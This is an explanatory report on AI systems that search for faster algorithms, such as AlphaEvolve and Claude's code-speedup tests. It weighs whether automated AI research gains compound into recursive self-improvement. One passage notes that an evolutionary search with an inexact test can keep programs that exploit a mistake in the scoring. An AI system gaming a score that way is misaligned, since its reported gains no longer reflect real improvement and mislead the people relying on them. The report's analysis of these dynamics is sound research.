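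The price of GPT-3-level performance has the longest record and is the most likely to fall a millionfold. That would take it from $60 to $0.00006 per million tokens. On a fully used H100 at $3 an hour, the arithmetic alone for a 3-billion-parameter model costs about half a cent per million tokens, roughly 90 times that target. Reaching it would take a combination of much smaller models, fewer bits per number and cheaper chips. If the price kept falling at the slower rate that Emberson and Roodman found for older capabilities, the total fall would pass a millionfold in about 2029, and hardware and competition would account for part of it.

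## AI systems that search for better algorithms, and whether the gains compound

Developers now use AI systems to look for faster algorithms, including algorithms for training and running AI. If each saving helped produce a better model that then found larger savings, many small gains could build up into a very large one. So far, most savings that developers have reported for large AI systems are a few per cent or less. Researchers disagree about whether such savings can sustain their own growth.

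### How the search works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-product scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, works by trial and selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that already solves it, and a test that gives any program a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose some of the best programs found so far and show them to a language model.
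2. Have the model write changed versions of them.
3. Run each new version through the test and record its score.
4. Add the good ones to the stored collection and start again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ideas. Neither model has to be right often, because the system discards ideas that fail the test.

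The method therefore works best when the test is fast and exact. A single machine can score 1,440 programs a day if each test takes one minute, but only 12 a year if each test takes a month of training. If the test is inexact, the search can end up with programs that were merely lucky or that exploit a mistake in the scoring, because it keeps whatever scores highest.

The method is well suited to speeding up a program whose output must stay the same, because a computer can check the output and time the run. It is much less suited to finding a training method that makes large models reason better, because each trial needs a training run and the tests of reasoning are imperfect.

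DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting how solutions were scored until the system produced valid ones.

Other groups can build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

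### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training is a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. It sped up one kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law shows how much of the training time that kernel took. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of about 18.7%. If p is the kernel's share of the total, then

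p × 18.7% = 1%

so p is about 5.3%. (If "23% faster" means 23% less time, p is about 4.3%.) Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%.

If Google repeatedly cut training time by 1% of its latest value, about 69 cuts would halve it and about 1,375 would reduce it a millionfold. But better kernels can't provide that many cuts, because they only bring the chip closer to its peak speed.

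AlphaEvolve also found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The saving applies to almost everything Google runs, including AI, but it comes from leaving less hardware idle, not from reducing the computation each job needs.

The system made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic when there are 10,000 earlier tokens. If attention also took a quarter of the running time, a 32.5% speedup would cut the total running time by about 6%.

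A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at some outside companies.

| Program | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra data written to storage |
| Software built with Google's compilers | nearly 9% less storage space |
| Routes for FM Logistic, a delivery company | 10.4% more efficient |
| A large transformer at Klarna, a payments company | training twice as fast, with better quality |
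| Models of the forces between atoms at Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | training and use about 4 times faster |

The twofold and fourfold gains are probably due in part to less optimized starting programs. Google's engineers had spent years tuning the programs that train Gemini, while a company with fewer specialists likely had more room for improvement. The figures come from Google, which sells access to the system.

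AlphaEvolve also saves engineers time. Google DeepMind says it took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that used to take people months. Tuning a kernel takes days instead of weeks. The time saved could matter more than the 1% cut in training time if it lets researchers test many more ideas.

### A 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

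Both models had the same task, so comparing them gives good evidence of progress. But the factor of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, just as the 53,292-fold speed-up in matrix multiplication depended on starting with plain Python. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest whose starting code was already good, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% per improvement on average. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

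METR then gave six AI models an already fast version of the code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Further spending on human work continued to bring better returns.

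### Why faster code has not doubled the pace of research

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In September 2026, the company still found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

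These findings are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose half of a project's time goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people four times faster, the project speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

Making the people infinitely fast would only double the pace.

Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and people then struggled to review code as fast as Claude produced it.

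By August, Anthropic's systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). If that work had once taken 26% of the total time and now took none, research and development overall would be about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

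Choosing what to work on remains harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from one model, Mythos Preview, above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

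In another experiment, Claude agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. On a scale from the weak model's own performance (0%) to full supervision (100%), two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so a method that scores well in a small experiment may save little or nothing in a large system.

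### How much room is left

People who expect much larger gains often point to the human brain. In a widely used 2020 estimate, Joseph Carlsmith calculated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person would reach adult skill with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much.

That factor is very uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which would put it anywhere from 5 to 50,000. The comparison also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. Grok 4 and a child learn different things, too, since Grok 4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read, while a child learns to move and see. The brain shows that learning with less computation is possible, but researchers would still have to find an algorithm that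 does it.

The brain may not be the limit either. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimated that once AI had taken over AI research, software could improve by roughly 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. The low end is a millionfold improvement. But this is a judgment about what physical and mathematical limits allow, and there is no known method for achieving such gains.

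Pueyo (2026), in *The $100M Worker*, extrapolates past trends over a shorter period. He expects algorithms to become about 300 times more efficient by 2030, improving roughly threefold a year for five years. One of the three trends he relies on is the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues called a naive extrapolation. Others point to fast catch-up progress, although part of it comes from distillation.

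Automated research is the largest possible source of new gains. Developers can run as many copies of an AI system as the available chips allow. In a paper described by InfoCom, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now working on the most advanced models. They also list hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as reasons this might not lead to runaway progress.

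### When gains would sustain themselves

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI, but writers use it for anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that builds its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their calculations. They ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stayed fixed. It would if

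(return to research) × (extra research from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

The first factor is the return on research effort, or how much efficiency improves when effort grows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the return is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, because research effort and training efficiency both appear to have grown about threefold a year.

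The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those points must make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point, compounded.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's poll suggests. This works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded.

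At 9%, the gains get smaller each time. Doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which eventually raises efficiency by another factor of 1.5. That leads to a gain of about 1.25, and later ones are smaller still. Together, the gains multiply efficiency about fivefold and then stop, unless people add more researchers or chips. At more than 15%, each gain would be larger than the one before.

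In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures above imply less than 2 times. Most of that difference could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times instead of 4. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

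The table uses the same formula to calculate the strength of the loop under different assumptions. Progress can sustain itself only if that strength exceeds 1.

| Productivity gain from AI | If training efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, so the conclusion can flip without an extreme estimate. But the table assumes that research effort still grows threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower, and so is every figure in the table.

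The loop may also get stronger as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest value can therefore be much higher than an average over sixteen points. Two of the paper's co-authors write in METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments, scale and harder ideas

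Most doubts about whether the gains compound concern computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI systems doing research would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, most of these systems might have to wait for them.

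How much this matters depends on whether clever planning can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute one for the other, but their results were inconclusive.

The problem is harder because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with training computation, so developers might never have seen its full value in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by available computation. In that case, AI could discover excellent algorithms but gain little from them until someone built more data centres.

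They also give a reason to doubt that this limit is permanent. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were using more computation every year and looking for algorithms that suited it. Human or AI researchers with a fixed amount of computation would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs.

Automated research may also speed up only some of the algorithms involved, in which case the others would limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the easy parts and slows when the remaining parts account for most of the computation.

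Ideas can also become harder to find. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors found that steady progress required ever more research effort. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noahpinion, describes similar evidence for AI from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has become more expensive even as progress has sped up. The agents in METR's NanoGPT test also quickly ran out of easy improvements.

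Better AI could pay for some of the missing computation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model where higher output finances more research and progress in one field helps others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. The result shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out compounding. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, well beyond the 26% Anthropic reported for its own work.

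Recent results in mathematics have made full automation look more plausible. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field. thezvi reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argues that the same methods should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI.

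Much of AI development has definite tests, such as the running time of a kernel. But checking a finished proof in Lean takes far less computation than finding out whether a new training method works at full scale. AI's results in mathematics are therefore evidence that AI will find many more algorithms of the kind AlphaEvolve looks for, but weaker evidence about methods that need a large training run to test.

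### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The latest evidence suggests a stronger feedback loop than Naam assumed. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that progress sped up in late 2025, but not because training computation grew faster. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

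The 80% is a share of the acceleration, so it doesn't show that research has doubled in speed. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast, AI would account for 0.4 of the extra 0.5. The report also relies on data that outsiders can't examine and on Anthropic's own capability index.

Several forecasters still moved their predictions to earlier dates after reading the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He also thinks some people are overreacting, since the report largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace.

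Outside researchers still lack the figures to calculate the loop's strength confidently. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computation they use for training, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also propose randomised trials that measure how much more research people complete when they switch to a more capable model.
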